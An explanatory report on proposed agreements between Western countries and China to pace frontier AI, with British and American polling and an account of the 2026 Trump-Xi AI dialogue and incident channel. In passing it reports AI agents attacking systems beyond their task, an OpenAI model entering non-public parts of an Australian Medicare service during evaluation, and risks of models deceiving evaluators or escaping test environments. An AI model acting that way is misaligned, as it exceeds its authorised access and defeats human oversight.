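# Agreements between Western and non-democratic countries on how fast and how AI is developed

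## What would such an agreement be, and who would have to sign it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, do most of the work of building these models. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some heads of those companies have proposed that governments agree on how fast this work may go and what precautions it needs. To have any real effect, an agreement would have to include China, which is non-democratic in the sense that voters cannot remove its government in free elections. As of early December 2026, there is no binding treaty on frontier AI between Western countries and China. Researchers have drafted possible treaties, and governments have issued a few statements and promised to keep talking.

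Many of the proposals aim to slow frontier AI development or to pause it, meaning stop it temporarily. Supporters mainly want to prevent three harms: humans losing control of AI systems, criminals or terrorists misusing them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a single company or government gaining enormous power by developing advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, illustrated loss of control with that year's OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to.

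Governments rank these harms differently. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China. Beijing sees AI partly as a danger to the regime and the Communist Party, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But a Chinese standards committee also lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments among its risks, the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) emphasizes authoritarian governments' use of AI to repress their own citizens, which Beijing is unlikely to list as a harm.

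States with different fears about AI could still sign the same agreement, since a halt to AI development meant to prevent loss of control would also delay misuse and mass unemployment. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that signatories who disagree about why they stopped will find it hard to agree on when it is safe to start again.

### Speed and manner

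Terms on speed set how fast AI capability may grow, or whether anyone may build a certain kind of model at all. Terms on how AI is developed set what tests a model must pass before release, which decisions humans must make, which incidents companies must report, and whether independent evaluators get access.

The clearest proposal on how fast AI is developed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades, while people keep using existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the American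 research institute RAND, gives an example of an agreement on how AI is developed. Developers would test how much each new frontier model helps someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, they would have to deal with it, and show by further tests that they had, before deploying the model on a large scale.

In practice, rules on how AI is developed also affect how fast it is developed, because a company that has to wait for test results goes slower. This is roughly what Amodei means by "pacing", in which model training continues but companies take enough time to safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines US legislation that includes both kinds of rule. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and it would set speed limits on recursive self-improvement,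 in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Speed limits can slow development less than one might expect. Finke notes that a cap on the computing power used in training would not amount to a pause, even if it were lower than what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

Speed is harder to agree on. In Kumari's account, the levels of global cooperation that Amodei envisages start with a ban on certain dangerous uses, followed by tests for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on self-improvement. A broad limit on the overall rate of progress comes last, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. A state that secretly ignored a speed limit might take the lead in the whole technology, whereas skipping a safety test would save it only some time and money. Amodei has an interest here, since his company sells frontier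 models and competes with Chinese developers. But an opinion article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, reaches a similar conclusion and ranks incident reporting as the most feasible subject for the two countries.

### From shared statements to binding treaties

Governments can put the same term into documents of very different strength, and a shared statement is the weakest. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither gave the other any way to check compliance.

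A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, that lowers mistrust without limiting anything. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is another such measure. These measures are easy to drop. According to War on the Rocks, Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

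In a voluntary commitment, a party promises to change its own conduct, but the promise is not legally binding. Companies have made most of the voluntary commitments on frontier AI. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. A government could also make one by declaring that its developers will run certain tests, whether or not its rivals do the same.

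The strongest form of agreement is a binding treaty with verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one such treaty, and any member may request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. According to Baker and colleagues, rivals would want something similar for AI because a state that holds back while its rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage. States may therefore refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check on each other.

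Verification can also determine what a treaty covers. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors could also spy. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection. An AI treaty could likewise end up covering only what the parties can observe from outside.

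The four kinds can also be stages. On a path that Scher and colleagues call hypothetical, Washington and Beijing begin with a joint declaration and the tracking of AI hardware. They then add secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits and test ways to check them. Arms control often developed in steps like these, but it has lately been going backwards. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have little appetite for new treaties, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article also warns that talks on confidence-building can become an end in themselves.

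### Why chips and training compute matter

Nearly every proposal that sets real limits relies on hardware. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its billions of internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. AI chips are specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run models.

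The numbers have to be large because training an advanced model takes so much computation. Scher and colleagues give a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most around 10¹⁵ operations a second. One chip would therefore need 4 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 127 years, and a thousand chips would need about 46 days. Real chips run well below their maximum, so training would take more chips or more time than this. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has multiplied by about 4.1 each year since 2010.

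Many proposals start from compute, even though it is only one of the things that make models better, because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity but cannot count ideas. A large cluster of chips is also hard to move or hide, while code and data can cross a border on a memory stick. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, drawing on a 2025 analysis, describes a single AI supercomputer with 200,000 chips that cost more than $7 billion, and puts one cluster's power demand at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 homes use.

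AI progress also depends on data and algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that both would continue to drive it if a treaty controlled only compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts some AI research, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

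### The states that count

The most important signatories would be the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. In Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, the two countries account for nearly all of the training compute behind frontier models. By the figure Finke uses, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

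These gaps roughly indicate how much each country's signature would matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody held the rest of the world to the same terms, the next developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. A pact among democracies only would leave out China, the second most advanced country. For that reason, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for a wider body linked to the United Nations.

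The states in the chip supply chain also matter because, although they train few frontier models, almost nobody can train one without them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply the fast memory that goes with them, as La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Japanese firms sell other chip-making equipment and many of the chemicals. China's own industry is still far from replacing these suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia.

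Because so few companies make the chips, the parties to a treaty could count new ones as they leave the factory. One of these companies, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and would be very unlikely to accept as a signatory. TSMC's cooperation would therefore probably have to come through Taiwanese law or an arrangement with Washington.

The countries that host data centres would also have to sign. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the data centres announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil at almost 24 gigawatts, eighty times the demand of the 300-megawatt cluster above. Developers may never build some of these. But companies can already rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to buy at home. NDTV reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has had access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a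 cloud provider. A treaty that covered only chips in the United States and China would leave this route open.

Britain has influence but few frontier developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is American-owned. The country hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government. It also has more data centres than China, 523 to 449 on the Stanford count in La Nación, but the number of buildings is a poor measure of computing power, and China has the second-largest share of the world's AI compute. Britain could help to draft a treaty, supply inspectors and bring other countries in, though its own signature would do very little to slow AI development.

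### Does it matter that some signatories are not democracies?

"Non-democratic" covers quite different governments. China is a one-party state at the frontier of AI. Russia has a vast nuclear arsenal but no model near the frontier, and the Gulf monarchies matter mostly as hosts and investors.

Regime type might matter mainly because evidence of cheating comes out more easily in some countries than in others. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would have to worry about journalists, lawsuits, congressional committees and its own staff. China has no free press or independent courts, and an engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would run a serious risk. Scher and colleagues observe that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own governments. Their draft adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers, though asylum helps only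 those who can get out of the country.

The difference also affects terms on how AI is developed. Chinese regulators can already inspect a company's training data and algorithms, Zhao told The Indian Express, but no Chinese rule requires an AI laboratory to keep an independent evaluator on its premises. American law does not require this either. Still, an evaluator who answers to the same party as the laboratory would reassure foreigners less than one who can publish criticism and go to court.

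A country's form of government is not a reliable guide to whether it will stick to an arms control agreement. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, and American inspectors verified it. It also ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that inspections did more than good faith to make Moscow comply. Democracies have also abandoned agreements. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. In 2019 it left the 1987 missile treaty as well, citing Russian violations. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask whether the United States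 would stay in an AI agreement after its next presidential election.

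## Do most Britons want to negotiate with non-democratic states over AI, and why?

Most Britons would probably support negotiating with China over AI, but there is no reliable percentage because none of the polls below included a question on whether the UK should negotiate with non-democratic countries over how fast and how AI is developed. Pollsters asked about pausing development, regulating it and letting other countries get ahead. In the most recent polls, about half of Britons or more gave the cautious answer on each of these topics.

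### The polls of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. Others in the industry gave similar warnings that month. Politico hired the polling company Public First to find out what the public thought. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Spain and Germany) between 13 and 15 September, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

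Respondents chose whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or carry on, because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits. In Britain 51% chose the pause, the highest share in the six countries, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the same poll. Germany had the lowest share, at 45%. Support for carrying on ranged from about 31% to 40%.

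The margin of error was 2.2 points, so the true British figure could be slightly under half. The pause still led by at least 11 points in Britain, which is too much for sampling error to explain. The wording is a bigger problem, because the first option combined two opinions, that today's AI is good enough and that development should pause. People who were satisfied with current chatbots could choose it without being afraid of AI.

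Public First also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind others in AI for the sake of safety. *Itt a felmérés* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, reports that 53% of Britons and Canadians would. It describes the benefit as guaranteed safety, whereas Digi24 describes it as a more responsible and safer approach. The difference matters because no government can guarantee safety, and some of the 53% might prefer to keep up if the gain in safety were small or doubtful.

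In a September Opinium poll for the radio station LBC, reported in *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37% of UK adults wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether. The combined 55% is close to the 51% in Politico's poll. Opinium also found that 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. Since about twice as many people chose the conditional pause as the permanent stop, British opinion seems to fit testing rules and temporary limits better than the decades-long halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows for.

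### Support before the warnings

Most Britons already wanted controls on AI well before September 2026. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, YouGov polled British voters for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 78% supported a global watchdog and 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. In another YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

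Of the questions put to Britons, the one about a global watchdog comes closest to asking about an international agreement. But some respondents may have pictured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes China and Russia, while others may have pictured a group of friendly governments.

ControlAI had an interest in getting high numbers, but an unconnected survey gave a similar result. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of eleven countries. More than four in five people in the UK wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. This was the highest share in the survey, while Italy and South Korea had the lowest, at around 60%.

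British views on these questions differ little by party. ControlAI found no party divide in its 2023 results, and NatCen, the research institute that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found similar support for AI regulation across the political spectrum. In Politico's poll, supporters of different parties in Europe and Canada were also wary of rapid development. If Prime Minister Andy Burnham makes international AI cooperation central to Britain's G20 presidency next year, as he has promised, he will probably not upset one party's voters much more than another's.

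### Why Britons might want an agreement

Pollsters asked Britons how they felt about AI, but not why they would or would not want to negotiate over it. Respondents' answers show fear of a catastrophe and distrust of AI companies. People might also want an agreement because they think slowing down alone would be useless, or because Britain would lose little from a slowdown, but both explanations are inferences.

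Fear of AI is common, though often mild. In Politico's poll, nearly two-thirds of Britons saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought this almost certain and 26% called the risk moderate. In each country, between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent. A YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults in December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned.

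Britons' fear that AI threatens human survival has grown quickly. In 2016, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's 2023 article *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* reports a jump after six years of tracking, in the year when ChatGPT became widely known. Because opinion has changed this quickly, it could change again in either direction.

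Many people who want stricter rules may be thinking about their jobs. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten of the UK public were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Sacchi and Buzzelli gave people different scenarios for AI in the workplace, and demand for strict regulation fell sharply when the scenario included new jobs as well as losses. A broad slowdown might help someone worried about redundancy by delaying job losses, but an agreement with China to test whether models can help with biological weapons would not.

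Distrust of AI companies is also widespread. According to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 59% of Britons have an unfavourable opinion of them, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. People seem to make an exception for the researchers. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), another Romanian report on Politico's poll, says the public regarded the researchers' warnings as genuine.

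Distrust of AI companies is a reason to want a regulator, which Parliament could create without consulting China. But most frontier developers are American, and Parliament has little say over what they build in the United States, though it can decide what they sell in Britain. Britons who distrust these companies therefore also have a reason to want an international agreement, though mainly with the United States.

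The hostility comes disproportionately from people who don't use AI. YouGov found that 76% of non-users had an unfavourable view of AI companies, against 34% of daily users. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, is quoted in Magyar Nemzet arguing that fear has so far run ahead of experience. A third of respondents to Politico's poll had never or hardly ever used AI software. Opinion might soften as more people use it, but people could also be avoiding AI products because they already dislike the companies that make them.

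People who want AI to slow down may support talks with China because they expect it to carry on otherwise. This explanation fits less well for the 53% of Britons who would accept falling behind, since they would apparently let Britain slow down even if other countries didn't. They might still want China to sign for safety, because slowing down in Britain would not protect them if a model trained in Shanghai escaped its developer's control.

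Britain also has less to lose from a slowdown than the United States or China. In Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, said Britain had a slim chance of competing with them in AI development and that its best hope was to lead the world in using AI. Falling behind is easier to accept when your country is unlikely to lead, which may be why most people in Britain and Canada would accept it while Americans are split. But Germany also has few frontier developers, and Germans were the least keen on a pause.

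### When caution has a price

In 2024 Public First asked Britons whether their country should prioritise staying at the technological frontier or developing AI responsibly, even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead. Responsible development won by only 43% to 39%. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank usually sceptical of heavy technology regulation, published the results. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a summary from the Center's parent organisation, describes the public as divided.

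American pollsters have asked comparable questions and got much more lopsided answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News survey of registered voters. *民意反差* (余), an article from a Hong Kong news agency, covers a YouGov poll from 10 to 14 September 2026, which asked 1,000 registered voters about cooperation with China. YouGov ran the poll for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, which supports advocacy groups.

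| Poll | Cautious option | Competitive option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, Britain, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | Stay at the technological frontier | 43% to 39% |
| Fox News, in Balara, United States, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| YouGov, in 余, United States, September 2026 | Cooperate with China to reduce AI risks | Win the AI race as quickly as possible | 85% for cooperation |

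Only the British question mentioned a downside to caution. Fox News offered careful development without spelling out that China might overtake, and YouGov offered cooperation without mentioning what the United States might have to give up. Much of the gap between 43% and 85% may therefore come from the wording rather than from a difference between Britons and Americans. Politico's American results support this reading. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

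In 2024, 43% of Britons put responsible development first, and in 2026, 53% said they would accept falling behind. The warnings may have changed people's minds in between, but the questions also differed. The earlier one named China as the country that might take the lead, while the later one, as the newspapers describe it, referred only to other countries, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects a real change in opinion.

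The 2024 question also didn't mention negotiation. Its premise was that China would press ahead if Britain was careful, which a successful agreement would prevent. Some of the 39% who wanted Britain to stay at the frontier might support a treaty that slowed China down too. Others would doubt that China would comply, and would expect a treaty to make Britain fall behind.

The word "ban" seems to put people off as well. Banning new AI research was the only policy Public First tested in 2024 that more people considered a bad idea than a good one. Yet only 21% thought that trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. A government might therefore easily win support for preventing superintelligence but struggle to win it for the research restrictions that some draft treaties describe as necessary.

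### Who pays for the polls

Campaigners and think tanks commission many of these polls, and clients usually help to choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. ControlAI, which wants limits on superintelligence, published large majorities for them, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which favours talks with China, published large majorities for talks. The Center for Data Innovation used the close result of 2024 to argue that Britons also cared about staying competitive. This doesn't make the numbers false. Bias is more likely to come from the questions than from the samples, because YouGov and Public First are established companies and biased samples would harm their reputations.

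NatCen's research and the eleven-country survey are better evidence on this point. Both found strong British support for regulation, but neither result concerns an agreement with China.

Other surveys found less anxiety about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Britons may be gloomier than most. In Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of American and British polling, found that results vary between surveys and that many people have both positive and negative feelings about AI. People who enjoy using chatbots can therefore also want governments to agree on limits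 for future ones.

### American opinion

A treaty depends far more on the United States signing it than on Britain doing so, so American voters matter more to its chances. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. However, respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

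Americans are more divided by party than Britons. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause and 40% favoured carrying on. Nearly half of Trump's voters also said that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

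Cooperation with China is more popular than one might expect from these figures. In YouGov's September poll, 79% of registered voters said that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism would serve American national security. About three-quarters of Republicans favoured cooperation. A Republican president could perhaps present an agreement on shared dangers to these voters as a security measure, but it would be harder to persuade those who worry about losing the lead to support a general slowdown.

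### Supporting talks without trusting China

People can want to negotiate with a government they distrust. In the same YouGov poll, 34% of American voters said the United States should treat China as a rival in AI. Since 85% preferred cooperation to racing, at least 19% must have held both views, assuming everyone answered both questions. Among voters aged 65 and over, 46% said China should be treated as a rival, compared with 15% of those under 30.

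People outside the United States also distrust the US government. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Distrust could lead a voter to demand strict inspections, or to decide that no treaty is worth signing. None of these polls asked Britons which of the two they would choose.

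China was the only non-democratic country named in these questions, so it is also unclear how far support for talks would extend to others, such as Russia or the Gulf monarchies. Many Britons who would accept talks with China might object to talks with Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

Britons also have not had to consider what their side would concede. Beijing might ask for Chinese inspectors in British data centres, or for permission to buy more advanced AI chips. The close result in 2024, when caution meant letting China take the lead, suggests support for negotiations would fall once voters heard terms like these.

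## What have Western and non-democratic countries agreed so far?

Dozens of countries joined the early efforts to agree on the dangers of AI, but the main developments of 2026 involved only the United States and China. None of the resulting agreements limits which models anyone may build or how quickly.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Twenty-eight countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, as did the European Union. Russia did not take part. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, intentionally or not. They resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies on them, which could differ by country. They also encouraged companies to be open about how they deal with dangerous capabilities. The declaration contains no required tests, deadlines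 or limits.

Later talks added little to this. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group without China agreed that governments should help test new models. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

The statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024 was much narrower. It required no change in US policy, since the United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022. It also applied to the armed forces and not to AI companies, so it did not restrict developers in either country. Officials from the two governments had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks more generally, but they held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

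The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to report each year on what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss policy, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body may address military AI, and the panel may not tell governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could still be useful to negotiators if its reports help rival governments agree on which dangers are real. But the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, will probably be less willing to rely on the findings of a panel whose appointment it opposed.

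### The Beijing and Washington summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they focused on trade and set up two joint bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits. The specific arrangements on AI date from September.

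The US and China held the first session of their AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the session was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). They are senior enough to make decisions and already know each other from the tariff negotiations. But because the AI dialogue is tied to the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could now hold up talks on AI safety.

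Trump did not want the summit to produce restrictions on AI. On the morning of 24 September, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's position seems to have differed, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he called for AI safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs.

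The White House published the results late the following evening, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main sentences. The two countries "established" a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange to follow by November, and "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. By this wording, the dialogue already existed in September, while the channel was only planned.

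China's foreign ministry described the same two measures under different names. Washington calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Chinese officials still use "AI". The difference matters little for a discussion forum but could cause trouble in a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft uses "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A ban on developing "super intelligence" would therefore cover either systems that don't exist yet or every chatbot on the market, depending on which definition the parties adopted.

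The leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, although the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

### Bessent's account of the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned the two countries to have no illusions about their differences.

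These terms concern how AI is developed, but they are weak because sharing a testing method does not oblige anyone to use it, or to hold back a model that fails. The list may also have been only Washington's. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary included neither item.

Chinese sources put more emphasis on the incident channel. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the talks as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to deal with specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said they could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen to a side that failed to do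 so. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say in AI governance.

### What the incident channel lacks

Two months after the September summit, neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work. Bessent said that it would let each side promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gave three examples of what might qualify: a stolen model, a computer intrusion carried out with AI, and a market crash. An intrusion might call for a warning within minutes, while the victim of a model theft would probably prefer to keep it quiet.

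A June 2026 incident shows why the threshold matters. An OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not hear about the incident until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

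If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, Beijing could easily have taken it for an American cyberattack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche considers a similar case in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times. He thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. Washington also can only pass on what it knows, so if a company takes three months to report an incident, a hotline will not make the warning arrive any sooner. The hotline would therefore work properly only if each country also required its developers to report incidents quickly to their own government.

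Neither side has said whether diplomats, military officers, intelligence officials or engineers would staff the channel. Engineers would be better at judging whether a model had escaped, but could not order anyone to stand down. Existing lines between the two countries have failed because nobody answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

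The governments have also not announced any duty to send an alert or to act on one. The United States and the Soviet Union went further during the Cold War. Their 1963 hotline only gave them a way to talk, but in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. A similar agreement on AI would name the kinds of incident that require a call and would oblige the country responsible to shut the model down. Such incidents may be harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a model can misbehave for weeks before anyone notices, while a detonation is unmistakable.

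### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Neither government is known to have published a joint text on AI from the meeting. Most claims about what they agreed come from American officials who spoke after returning home.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the understanding both as requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" made by AI and as ruling out autonomous AI in "major military actions". A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle without human approval would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second.

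The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the White House included the Lima agreement in its written account of the meeting, whereas the Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Checking would be very difficult in any case, since an outside observer usually cannot tell whether a person or a computer approved an attack.

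The same day, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI. This was a clear change from September, when he had wanted to leave things as they were. He was under some pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two countries would negotiate them.

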